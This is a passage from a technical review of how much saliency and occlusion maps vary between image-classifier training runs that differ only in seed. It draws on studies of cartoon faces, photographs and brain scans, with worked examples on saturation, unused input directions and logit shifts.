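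The other seven-eighths may not come from the order of the data alone. Much of it may come from the interaction between order and initial weights, if the same sequence of batches affects networks differently depending on where they start. Isolating the effect of order would require runs with the same order and different initial weights, which Woerl and colleagues did not train.

In *Great Minds Think Alike*, Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024) trained 100 networks from each of two sets of starting weights, using the same 100 data orders for both sets. They then compared the networks' input gradients by cosine similarity.

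| Starting weights | Data order | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | 0.0753 |
| Different | Same | 0.0758 |
| Same, first set | Different | 0.0879 |
| Same, second set | Different | 0.0855 |

Sharing the starting weights made the maps slightly more similar, while sharing the data order made practically no difference. By the calculation used above, the starting weights alone account for 1.1 to 1.4% of the variation and the data order alone for about 0.05%, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Almost 99% comes from the combination of the two, along with any rounding differences in the hardware. The data order greatly affects an individual network, but its effect on one network is almost no help in predicting its effect on another with different starting weights.

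The starting weights thus account for a share of the variation about ten times smaller than in the ResNet18 experiment. The length of training may be one reason. Wang and colleagues trained until the loss on the training data was close to zero, and they expected the influence of the starting weights to fade over more epochs. They did not test this, and the architectures also differed. In both studies, though, fixing the starting weights and reshuffling the data would still leave most of the variation.

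### Later measurements

Wang and colleagues' main experiments come closest to an independent replication. They trained 100 networks at each of five widths, for small and large versions of a plain convolutional network and a ResNet, and compared gradients on 1,000 test images from each of three datasets. Similarity rose with width, as in the FashionMNIST experiment, and the trend held with other optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. Similarity was close to zero before training, so what agreement there is comes from learning. Depth had a less regular effect, with the most similar gradients found between networks with similar numbers of layers.

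A narrow network's gradients resembled a wide network's more than they resembled those of another narrow network that differed only in its seed. This is because gradients from networks of all widths scatter around nearly the same average direction, and those from wide networks lie closer to it.

For networks of the same size, harder datasets gave lower similarity. Very small datasets can remove almost all agreement between runs. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient saliency to select the most important measurements for networks trained on molecular data from heat-stressed corals. Agreement between seeds was between 0.00 and 0.06 on an index where 0 means random selection and 1 means identical selections. These data are not images, and a network has little chance of learning a stable ranking from so few samples.

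Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet50 networks on separate halves of ImageNet, with 500,000 photographs each. The networks differed in training data as well as seed, so the figures don't measure seed variation alone, and they come from only one pair of networks. They are still useful for comparing methods. The two networks' plain gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.163 and shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels. Their Grad-CAM maps had a much higher SSIM of 0.872, but shared only about 99 of their top 500 pixels.

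Ye and Farnia attribute Grad-CAM's high SSIM to its concentrated, block-like patterns. Two such maps can look similar overall even when their peaks are in different places. This supports the suspicion that Grad-CAM's high SNR partly reflects the coarse shape of its maps. SmoothGrad raised the SSIM of the gradient maps to 0.227 and roughly doubled the overlap of their top pixels. However, the more noise SmoothGrad adds to the image, the further its map departs from the network's actual gradient.

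Coarse maps may be enough for questions about a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses Grad-CAM scores for image regions to look for networks that rely on irrelevant cues. Individual maps can vary with the seed, but the correlations the method computes from them remained stable in both architectures tested.

Maps are also more stable when the runs share most of their weights. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, predicted how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They froze pretrained networks and trained only a small set of final layers, ten times per architecture with different seeds and data splits. The attribution maps were mostly consistent within an architecture, but agreement between architectures was generally weak even when the predictions were equally good. The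 ten variants all used the same frozen features, so their consistency is not evidence that networks trained from scratch would agree.

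## Do occlusion maps change less than saliency maps?

An occlusion map records the effect of covering a whole patch of the image, so noise in the gradients need not appear in it. Martins's thesis, the most extensive comparison of occlusion and saliency maps, computes both from the same 2,400 networks. In more than half of her set-ups, saliency maps of the same image from different networks differed more than saliency maps of different images from the same network. This never happened with occlusion maps. By another of her measures, however, occlusion maps were more consistent than saliency maps on only two of four tasks. Coarse occlusion windows or overconfident networks could also explain part of the advantage of occlusion maps.

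### Twelve set-ups with cartoon faces

Martins used drawings of cartoon faces, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. Her networks had three, four or five convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling. Each network learned one of four tasks: classifying face shape (seven classes), facial hair (15) or glasses (12), or recognising "intellectuals", a category she invented for faces that combine certain styles of glasses and facial hair.

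She trained 200 networks for each of twelve combinations of architecture and task (three architectures, four tasks), and made both kinds of map for 1,000 randomly chosen test images. Each combination therefore has 19,900 pairs of networks for every image and 499,500 pairs of images for every network. She expected the maps to vary more between images than between networks, and checked whether they did.

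For saliency maps it often wasn't. Section 3.4 of the thesis and its conclusion each list the set-ups in which between-network variability was larger, but the lists don't match.

| Task | Reversed according to section 3.4 | Reversed according to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Face shape | None | 5 layers |
| Facial hair | 4 and 5 layers | 4 and 5 layers |
| Glasses | 3, 4 and 5 layers | 3, 4 and 5 layers |
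| Intellectuals | 4 and 5 layers | 3 and 4 layers |

Section 3.4 lists seven reversed set-ups and the conclusion lists eight. The two lists share six set-ups and disagree about three. Martins plotted the averages but did not print their values, so the correct list cannot be determined from the text. The saliency averages all lay between roughly 4 and 5.5, so the reversal is modest, though it occurred in all three architectures for glasses.

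The averages for occlusion maps lay between about 0.5 and 2.5, and the between-image average was the larger of the two in all twelve set-ups. An occlusion map has only 256 cells, while a saliency map has 16,384 pixels, so the lower averages do not by themselves mean better agreement. The two kinds of map can be compared only by which variability is larger.

The runs apparently did not split into a few groups with different solutions. In the four-pixel example, where every run relied on either the top or the bottom row, the saliency distances between runs would cluster at two values, 0 and 2. Martins tested whether each image's saliency distances had more than one peak, and in every set-up at least 94% of the images had only one. She also plotted the networks in two dimensions according to how similarly they arranged the images, and no groups appeared.

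Agreement was higher for some images than for others. In the glasses task, the peaks for different groups of images lay at clearly different distances, so an average over 1,000 images can be a poor guide to any one of them.

### Why the yardstick is low for cartoon faces

The reversal can occur even when the networks work perfectly, because the cartoon faces are aligned, with the eyes, mouth and chin in nearly the same place in every picture. A network that classifies glasses should rely on the area around the eyes each time, so its maps of different faces will look alike. Between-image variability is therefore low, and a moderate amount of variation between networks can exceed it.

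*How Good is your Explanation?* rejects distances between maps of different images because objects move, turn and change size from one picture to the next. Two maps can be far apart even when the network used the same feature in both, or close together when it used different features at the same location. Large variability between maps of different photographs may therefore reflect only where the objects are.

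The mix of classes also affects between-image variability. Most faces in the random sample had no beard, and most had no glasses. A network's maps for two faces without glasses probably differ little, so a sample full of such faces lowers between-image variability further. When Martins instead used 40 images from each class, the two variabilities became much more similar for glasses and intellectuals. For facial hair, the reversal disappeared in all three architectures, but every other task still had a reversal in at least one architecture.

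The networks were the same in both samples, so the choice of images must account for part of the original result, but not all of it. Face shape had roughly equal classes from the start, and its figures hardly changed. Balancing the classes also made little difference to the occlusion results.

Faint background speckle is an unlikely cause, since removing it barely changed the ratio of the two variabilities.

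Martins also tested whether the coarse window caused the better result with occlusion. She repeated the measurement with a 4 by 4 window on 200 of the images, using only the three-layer networks that classified glasses. Both variabilities increased, and the between-image variability was still the higher of the two.

Some increase was expected because the smaller window gives four times as many cells. If covering each of the four small cells lowered a network's probability as much as covering the large cell they replace, every distance would double without any change in agreement. The unchanged order is more informative, but it comes from one of the twelve set-ups. A map made with a 4 by 4 window is still much coarser than a saliency map.

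### Agreement about which images have similar maps

Martins also compared the networks in a way that does not depend on the size of the distances. For each network, she listed the distance between its maps for each pair of images, then correlated the lists of every two networks. A high correlation means that if one network gives two faces similar maps, the other tends to as well.

The table shows the average correlation between networks.

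| Task | Saliency, 3 layers | Saliency, 4 layers | Saliency, 5 layers | Occlusion, 3 layers | Occlusion, 4 layers | Occlusion, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face shape | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.334 | 0.451 | 0.491 | 0.474 |
| Facial hair | 0.653 | 0.605 | 0.588 | 0.396 | 0.383 | 0.392 |
| Glasses | 0.543 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.512 | 0.452 | 0.425 |
| Intellectuals | 0.452 | 0.508 | 0.514 | 0.555 | 0.548 | 0.557 |

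For every architecture, occlusion maps were more consistent than saliency maps for face shape and intellectuals, but less consistent for facial hair and glasses. The average correlation over the twelve set-ups was 0.51 for saliency and 0.47 for occlusion, so occlusion has no general advantage by this measure.

Oddly, saliency does better than occlusion on facial hair and glasses, two of the tasks in which the reversal was most common. The large classes without beards or glasses may explain both results. They lower the average distance between images, which makes a reversal more likely. They also give the distances a simple pattern, because two faces without glasses have similar maps while a face with glasses has a different one. If every network reproduces this pattern, the networks' lists of distances will correlate even when their maps differ. Martins found that the networks treated these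 large classes similarly, but she did not test the explanation by computing the correlations for the balanced samples.

This measure can also miss complete disagreement. The two four-pixel networks highlight opposite rows in every image, yet their lists of distances are the same, so their correlation is 1. The correlations show that networks group the images in partly similar ways, but not that they rely on the same pixels.

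### The trial with photographs

To test images less artificial than cartoons, Martins trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 photographs. VGG11 is a chain of eight convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and has about 32 million weights, compared with at most about 265,000 in the networks trained on cartoons. Accuracy was only about 80% with all ten classes, so she dropped the five with the most test errors and kept cars, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. She reports training 200 networks in the methods section, but her results, which she calls preliminary, come from 80 networks and 500 images.

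For the photographs, the saliency maps had a between-network variability of 4.39 and a between-image variability of 5.49. The first was lower, as expected, and their ratio of 0.80 was more reassuring than in any of the cartoon set-ups. But the correlation between the networks' lists of distances was only 0.315, which was lower, and so less reassuring, than in any of the cartoon set-ups.

The higher between-image variability may come from the variety of the photographs. The architecture, the resolution and the task also changed, so it's unclear from the trial which difference removed the reversal.

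For the occlusion maps, she used a 2 by 2 window, which covers the same share of a 32 by 32 photograph as the 8 by 8 window did of a cartoon. Many of the maps from one network were almost identical. For one photograph, all 80 networks gave the predicted class a probability of exactly 1, and the occlusion maps stayed flat until she enlarged the window to 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the picture.

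Martins then dropped the between-network analysis of occlusion for this set-up. An average can include the zero distances between identical maps, but the density curves and correlations she used need values that vary. Her finding that occlusion maps do not show the reversal therefore applies only to cartoon faces and small networks.

### How saturated probabilities hide disagreement

A probability is saturated when it is so close to 1 that large changes in the logits barely change it. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the other's. The probability of the correct class is 0.88, and covering a patch that halves this lead lowers it to 0.73. If the lead is 20, halving it lowers the probability from almost exactly 1 to 0.99995. The patch accounts for half of the lead in both cases, but in the second case it is invisible on the map.

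Two saturated networks could therefore depend on different patches and still have nearly identical occlusion maps. Measuring the change in the logit instead of the probability would reveal the difference.

The cartoon networks also show signs of saturation. In four of the six example occlusion maps that Martins printed from two facial-hair networks, covering some part of the face lowered the probability to 0.3 or less, but in the other two it never fell below about 0.95. For many images, especially with three-layer networks, a large share of the 200 networks gave nearly identical occlusion maps. Martins suggested that the window might be too coarse, or that the influential areas might be small and the same in many images, such as the sides of the cheeks for face shape.

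The way she scaled the maps adds to the problem. She rescaled the saliency maps, so even a network whose probability hardly changes with any pixel gets a map with values up to 1. The thesis mentions no such rescaling for occlusion maps, and the printed examples have very different ranges. A saturated network can therefore have a flat occlusion map but a noisy saliency map with values up to 1.

The between-image yardstick doesn't correct for this, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the images are so easy that covering any one cell leaves the probability at 1 in every network. In each of the other images, covering a single cell lowers the probability from 1 to 0, and every network has a different, randomly placed cell for every image. The distances are then as follows:

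- Two flat maps are 0 apart.
- A flat map and a map with one low cell are 1 apart.
- Two maps with low cells in different places are √2, or 1.41, apart.

Two networks' maps of the same image are at a distance of 0 for half of the images and 1.41 for the other half, so the average distance between networks is 0.71. When maps of different images are compared, both are flat in a quarter of the pairs (distance 0), only one is flat in half of them (distance 1), and both have a low cell in the remaining quarter (distance 1.41). The average distance between images is therefore 0.85. This is larger than the average between networks, as it should be for a trustworthy method, even though the networks agree only on which images are easy and never on the location of the low cell.

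The real maps resemble this example in that the distances between one network's occlusion maps in the intellectuals task had peaks near 0, 1 and, most clearly with five layers, 1.4. One would expect these distances if covering a single cell often reduced the probability from about 1 to about 0. Martins did not interpret the peaks this way, and other patterns could produce them. But given these peaks, much of the apparent agreement in this task may come from easy images with flat maps.

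The facial hair task provides better evidence about occlusion maps, because it had the fewest images with almost identical maps across networks. Most distances between networks were around 2. Saturation seems to matter less here, yet maps still varied more between images than between networks. The task also had the lowest occlusion correlations, at about 0.39, so different networks still produced considerably different maps.

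The near-identical maps were less common in networks with more layers. Depth may not be the reason, because the deeper networks in this experiment also have fewer weights. Each pooling step shrinks the input to the fully connected part, so for the glasses task the three-layer network has about 265,000 weights and the five-layer network only 91,000.

### How coarse maps increase agreement

Occlusion maps have one value per block of pixels, so a fair comparison would use block averages of the saliency maps. Martins did not include these averages.

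Such averaging can make maps much more similar. Suppose the saliency maps of two networks share a smooth pattern but have independent noise at every pixel, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 and therefore a cosine similarity of 0.2. Averaging over 8 by 8 blocks keeps a pattern that is constant within each block but divides the standard deviation of the noise by 8, the square root of 64. The signal-to-noise ratio rises to 4 and the cosine similarity to 0.94, with no change to either network. Neighbouring pixels share some of the noise in real gradients, so the actual gain would be smaller.

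*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) shows the effect on real photographs. It computes gradient maps for patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels. Between two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet, these maps had a much higher structural similarity than ordinary pixel maps. The networks' training images differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, but it does show that gradient maps can become more consistent without occlusion.

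A coarse map is not necessarily worse, since blocks of 8 by 8 pixels may be fine enough to show whether a network used the glasses or the chin. But averaging over blocks then increases agreement by locating the important region less precisely. A 16 by 16 window moved across a 32 by 32 photograph in steps of 16 pixels produces a map with only four cells, so two networks can agree on the most important one by chance a quarter of the time.

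### Three tests on brain scans

Researchers in brain imaging have also compared occlusion or related covering methods across training runs. In the study closest to a direct test, *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained ten networks with identical settings to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Starting weights and batch order differed between runs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two groups, ranged from 83% to 90%.

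The researchers compared occlusion with three methods that work backwards through the network. Gradient*input multiplies the derivative at each point by the point's brightness. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients through the ReLUs, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score over the input. For each run, the researchers averaged the maps of correctly classified patients and divided the average by its highest value. They then measured the distances between the runs' averaged maps and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring brain regions two runs shared. The rankings in the table use each region's total score and its score relative to its size.

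| Method | Distance between runs | Shared top ten, total score | Shared top ten, relative to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient*input | 3,102 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,930 | 96.6% | 80.6% |
| LRP | 2,241 | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Occlusion | 25,553 | 84.6% | 74.2% |

Occlusion was by far the least consistent method when measured by the distance between maps. When measured by shared regions, it was better than gradient*input, the nearest relative of the plain saliency map, but worse than the other two methods. Eitel and Ritter suggested that occlusion's coarse maps caused the large distances. Geometry supports this, since two maps that each have a bright block of 10 by 10 by 10 points, in different places, are 45 apart, while two maps with single bright points are 1.41 apart. The distances can't show which method is more stable without the distances between maps of different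 images for comparison.

Comparing the maps by shared regions is fairer because the brain is divided in the same way for every map. In this comparison, occlusion maps agree more between runs than gradient*input maps do, though large regions also tend to get higher total scores, which increases agreement between runs under any method.

A different covering method showed the reversal that Martins never saw with occlusion. In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) searched for the smallest smooth mask that made a network classify Alzheimer's patients as healthy. The mask filled the covered areas with the highest possible value for grey matter, the tissue that the disease destroys, instead of the colour grey.

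Masks were compared by the cosine similarity of their distributions over 120 brain regions. Masks from five runs with the same training data but different starting weights had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.80 for masks for different patients and 0.94 for repeated scans of the same patient. Retraining the network thus changed the mask more than changing the patient did.

The comparison is uneven because Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues used one mask for a whole group of patients to compare runs, but one mask per scan to compare patients. The penalty on mask size and roughness was also 100 times as strong for the single-scan masks. The scans were aligned to a common template, so masks for different patients ought to be similar, like maps of different cartoon faces.

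They also applied the mask from one run to the network from another. The second network still gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.82, so hiding what mattered to one network had little effect on the other. This test doesn't depend on how one measures the distance between maps. However, the search may have found weaknesses peculiar to one network, and a mask that has little effect on a second network doesn't prove that the second network doesn't use the area.

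The most favourable result comes from a much larger dataset, the brain scans of 10,000 people used in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* (Abrol, Fu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained networks to sort people into ten classes by gender and age group, and the networks were right about 58% of the time. Over 20 repetitions, they computed the relevance of each brain region from gradients and from occlusion, covering one whole region at a time.

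The relevance of most regions stayed within a narrow range across the repetitions, apart from a few outlying runs. The regions' average relevance according to gradients correlated at 0.92 with their average relevance according to occlusion. Because these averages were taken over all 20 networks, the correlation would be high even if individual networks varied a great deal, provided that the variation averaged out.

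Besides changing the seed, Abrol and colleagues drew new training, validation and test samples for each repetition, so the maps came from different people as well as different networks. New data would normally add variation, which makes the narrow ranges more impressive. But two training samples shared about 81% of their people on average, since each took 10,000 from a pool of 12,314. Abrol and colleagues recommended a further test on separate samples or a second dataset.

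Their result is compatible with large differences between individual maps, because averaging over more than a thousand people and over whole brain regions removes most of the detail that can differ between networks. If the relevance of a region is a sum over all its points, large regions will also have high scores in every run and under both methods.

Few later studies examine plain occlusion maps. Woerl and colleagues did not include sliding-window occlusion among their eight methods. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies how training can make gradient maps more stable, but leaves open whether its findings extend to methods that alter the input, such as occlusion.

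## Why do equally accurate networks produce different maps?

Saliency and occlusion maps depend only on the function a network computes, so training runs that end with different weights can still produce the same maps.

### Different weights, same function

Some differences between two runs' weights don't affect the function the network computes. The channels of a hidden layer can be in any order, as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Convergent Learning* that such reordering creates many equivalent solutions. The first layer of their networks has 96 channels, which can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways.

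*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) describes another such change. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant it adds) while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. Neither change can alter a saliency map or an occlusion map.

### Two pixels with the same value

A linear network with two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, shows how two training runs can fit the data equally well but learn different functions. The network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training image, both pixels have the same brightness t, and the correct output is t. The network outputs (w₁ + w₂)t for these images, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

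With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on an image changes both weights by the same amount:

change in w₁ = change in w₂ = −η(w₁ + w₂ − 1)t²

Training therefore moves the sum of the weights to 1 but never changes the difference between them. The table shows two runs with different starting weights. The last four rows give the output for an image with two white pixels (brightness 1), first with neither covered, then with one or both covered in black (brightness 0).

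| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.9, −0.3) | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| Difference, before and after training | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Final weights, which are also the saliency map | (1.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Output, nothing covered | 1 | 1 |
| Output, left pixel covered | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Output, right pixel covered | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Output, both pixels covered | 0 | 0 |

The saliency maps have a cosine similarity of only 0.02. The one-pixel occlusion maps also differ, with the left pixel mattering most in the first network and the right pixel in the second, but the networks give matching results when both pixels are covered.

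The maps differ because covering one pixel creates an image with two different brightness values. No training image was like that, so training did not make the networks give the same output for it. Covering both pixels creates an image with equal values, for which the two networks always give the same output. This is true of any covering colour, not just black, as long as both pixels get the same one.

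### What training leaves unchanged

The same reasoning applies to a linear network with any number of input pixels. The gradient of the loss is a sum of training images, each multiplied by a number that depends on the network's error for that image. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds some combination of training images to the weights.

If a pattern of pixel changes v is at right angles to every training image x, so that v·x = 0, then no combination of training images has a component along v. Training therefore leaves the component of the weights along v unchanged. In the two-pixel case, v is (1, −1).

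Training doesn't change any part of the starting weights that doesn't affect the outputs for the training images. In a linear network, this part appears directly in the saliency map. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, its weight never changes, and the map shows the weight's random starting value there.

The rule is exact for ordinary gradient descent, whatever the order of the batches. It may not hold for Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately and is the optimiser in most of Woerl and colleagues' experiments. Even with Adam, the weight of a pixel that is always black keeps its initial value.

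Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar but rarely identical. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.01 and that the correct output is their average. The single best solution gives each pixel a weight of 0.5. But with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent removes only about 5% of the starting difference between the weights in 10,000 steps. In practice, training would stop long before two runs with different starting weights agreed.

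Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of the rule for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They assumed that the images vary in only some of the d possible directions, leaving ℓ directions unused, and that training changes only the first layer. If k of the m hidden units are active for an image, the part of the gradient in the unused directions almost certainly has a length of at least

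√(kℓ / 2md)

when ℓ is large. With half of the units active and half of the directions unused, this is 0.35, and a matching upper limit is 0.71.

Melamed and colleagues wanted to explain adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, and did not compare maps. But the starting weights are random, so the part of the gradient that comes from them will point in a different direction in each run.

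The proof also suggests that this noise can be reduced by starting with smaller weights or by using weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0001, the untrained part falls to 37% of its starting size after 100,000 steps.

Real photographs satisfy the assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the images vary a little in the others too.

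### Why covering a window can reduce the noise

If a network is roughly linear, covering a window of m pixels changes its output by about the sum of the pixels' contributions. Each contribution is the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, multiplied by the pixel's change in brightness. Suppose the change in brightness is the same for all m pixels, and each derivative has mean μ and standard deviation σ across runs.

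The signal in the sum is then mμ. Independent deviations partly cancel, as in block averages of a saliency map, so their sum has a standard deviation of only √m·σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √m times that of a single pixel.

By this calculation, a window of 4 by 4 pixels would raise a ratio of 0.59 to 2.36.

The gain depends on the signal having the same sign throughout the window. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have a brightness of 0.8 and derivatives of +4 and −4. Covering them with grey (0.5) changes the output by −1.2 and +1.2, which cancel. A window over the edge of an object can lose its signal this way.

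A gain of √m also requires the noise to be independent between pixels. If the deviations of any two pixels in the window have a correlation of ρ, the gain is √(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)). For an 8 by 8 window, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the gain from 8 to about 3. Negative correlations raise the gain above √m. In the two-pixel example, one weight is too high by exactly as much as the other is too low, so covering both pixels removes all the noise.

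This may be partly why Martins found a reversal with saliency maps of cartoon faces but never with occlusion maps, though saturated probabilities could also have contributed. Woerl and colleagues use similar arithmetic to explain why wider networks have less noisy gradients. In their view, a wider network averages over more paths from the pixels to the output.

### Logits can shift without changing the probabilities

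The labels also leave part of the logits undetermined. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered what happens when one adds the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit. In the softmax formula, every exponential is then multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ exp(S_j + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_j)

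Adding the same function g of the input image to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged for every image. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

Suppose a network has a "dog" logit of 2x₁ and a "cat" logit of 0, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels. A second network adds 5x₂ to both logits. The saliency map of the "dog" logit is (2, 0) in the first network and (2, 5) in the second, so the second map shows x₂ as the more important pixel. Yet x₂ has no effect on either network's probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could likewise end with equal outputs and probability gradients but very different logit gradients.

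Occlusion maps usually record probabilities, which avoids this problem. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the effect of removing pixels by the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit. However, probabilities saturate when a network is very confident. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, because g cancels and the difference has no upper limit.

Work by Kunin and colleagues suggests that training runs do end with different shifts. Each feature that enters the last layer has one weight per class. Adding the same amount to all of these weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training changes the sum of the weights only through weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero. Kunin and colleagues proved this and confirmed it in VGG-16, a 16-layer network. The average of a network's logits is therefore a weighted sum of its last-layer features, and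 the weights in that sum still reflect the random start.

The paper does not discuss saliency maps, so the size of the effect on them is estimated here. The average of independent starting weights has 32% of the standard deviation of a single weight with ten classes, and 3% with 1,000 classes. The shift therefore probably adds little noise when there are many classes, and subtracting the gradient of the average logit would remove it.

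Gradients can still be unreliable when they are computed from probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret also imagined adding a rapid ripple to the loss. A ripple with a height of only 0.001 can change the derivatives by 10 if it oscillates fast enough, so two networks can have almost the same loss for every image but very different gradients.

Occlusion maps are less sensitive than saliency maps to small differences between networks. If two networks' probabilities never differ by more than 0.001 on both the original and the covered images, the drops in their occlusion maps cannot differ by more than 0.002. But the two-pixel example shows that having close probabilities on ordinary images does not guarantee close probabilities on covered ones.

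Logit gradients often highlight the object even though the labels do not determine these gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that this happens because the logits also contain information about how typical an image is of its class. They tested this by training networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using penalties that strengthened or weakened this information. Strengthening it made the gradients better at identifying pixels that the classifier could do without, and weakening it made them worse.

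Accuracy also fell, from 78.0% to 72.2% and 74.9%, so the networks differed in more than their gradients. A plain penalty on the size of the gradients also improved the maps and reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points. The experiment did not compare seeds, but it shows that details of training can change the gradients much more than the accuracy.

### Many solutions with similar accuracy

Redundancy in photographs extends beyond neighbouring pixels to larger features. A dog's ears, muzzle and fur usually appear together, and a network might recognise most dogs from any one of them. If so, training runs could weight these features differently and still be equally accurate, as in the two-pixel example.

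*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on test data like the training data. One of its examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the time D people stay infectious. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. Many pairs of values fit these numbers equally well, but some of their forecasts for the peak differ by orders of magnitude.

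The same paper has a mathematical result for a simple network with a random, untrained first layer. With very many units and training examples, two random draws of this layer produce networks with the same test error, but the functions they compute are almost as different as that error allows. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple that network's error while barely affecting the other's.

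D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, yet two networks gave different labels to 16% of the test images on average. The standard deviation of the accuracy rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the images. Like pixelated images, the partly covered photographs used to make occlusion maps differ from the training images, so networks may disagree about them more than about ordinary photographs.

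The labels in this experiment differed between runs, so the runs must have learned different functions. They may have relied on different parts of the object, which would plausibly explain different maps, but D'Amour and colleagues did not make any maps to test this.

It is also unclear how a run arrives at one solution instead of another. In the linear example, the starting weights alone determine the solution. This does not appear to be true of deep networks, because most of the variation between maps remained in the experiments with fixed starting weights.

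Untrained weights could still contribute to the differences between maps. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the later layers, which can combine the same first-layer weights differently in every run. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that almost all the variation comes from the combination of starting weights and data order.

Woerl and colleagues found much more noise in nonlinear networks than in linear ones, and offered two possible explanations. Training might amplify small numerical errors, or the runs might converge to different minima of the loss. Their experiments could not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true, since a tiny early difference could lead a run to a different minimum.

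### Depth makes gradients change faster

In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over the paths from a pixel to the output, and a path counts only if every unit on it is active. Two images that activate different units therefore have different gradients. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) calculates how quickly this difference grows with depth.

If each image activates half of the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both of two images, then half of the units active for the first image are also active for the second. Each additional layer then halves the share of active paths that the images have in common, so after L layers the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.03 for five layers and 0.001 for ten.

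Shortcuts between layers, as in a ResNet, slow this decline. For networks with shortcuts and normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues predicted a correlation of 0.7 after 100 layers if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 without the scaling.

The proofs apply to fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to weaken the effect. The proofs also compare two images in one network, so extending them to one image in two separately trained networks is a conjecture. If the gradient depends on exactly which units an image activates, two runs in which the same image activates different paths may have unrelated gradients even when their predictions agree.

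The measurements only partly support this idea. In Woerl and colleagues' experiments, plain gradients were noisier in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer ResNet's gradients were about as noisy as those of a 19-layer network without shortcuts, as expected if shortcuts reduce noise. But Wang and colleagues found no such consistent effect of depth.

Rapidly changing gradients would also give occlusion an advantage unrelated to the number of pixels in the window. The change in output between the original and the covered image equals the gradient added up along the line between them, so fluctuations along that line partly cancel. Integrated Gradients uses a similar sum, and in all six of Woerl and colleagues' set-ups it had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the plain gradient.

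### Do two runs learn the same features?

Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different starting weights, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each channel in one network, they found the channel in the same layer of another whose activity had the highest correlation with its own over the validation images.

| Convolutional layer | Channels with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
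| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

Some features were nearly identical in both networks, while others appeared in only one. The early layers had the most in common.

A missing match does not prove that a network lacks the feature, because two networks may divide the same information differently. One might use six channels for faces, for instance, and the other five. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels. On average, a fairly good prediction took 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second.

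If the next layer compensates for such a rearrangement, the network computes the same function and produces the same maps, so the low matching rates overstate how much the networks differ. But from the third layer on, even the weighted sums predicted poorly. Li and colleagues could not tell whether these layers had learned different features or whether their fitting method had failed to find the correspondence.

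## Does the variation come from the networks or from the explanation methods?

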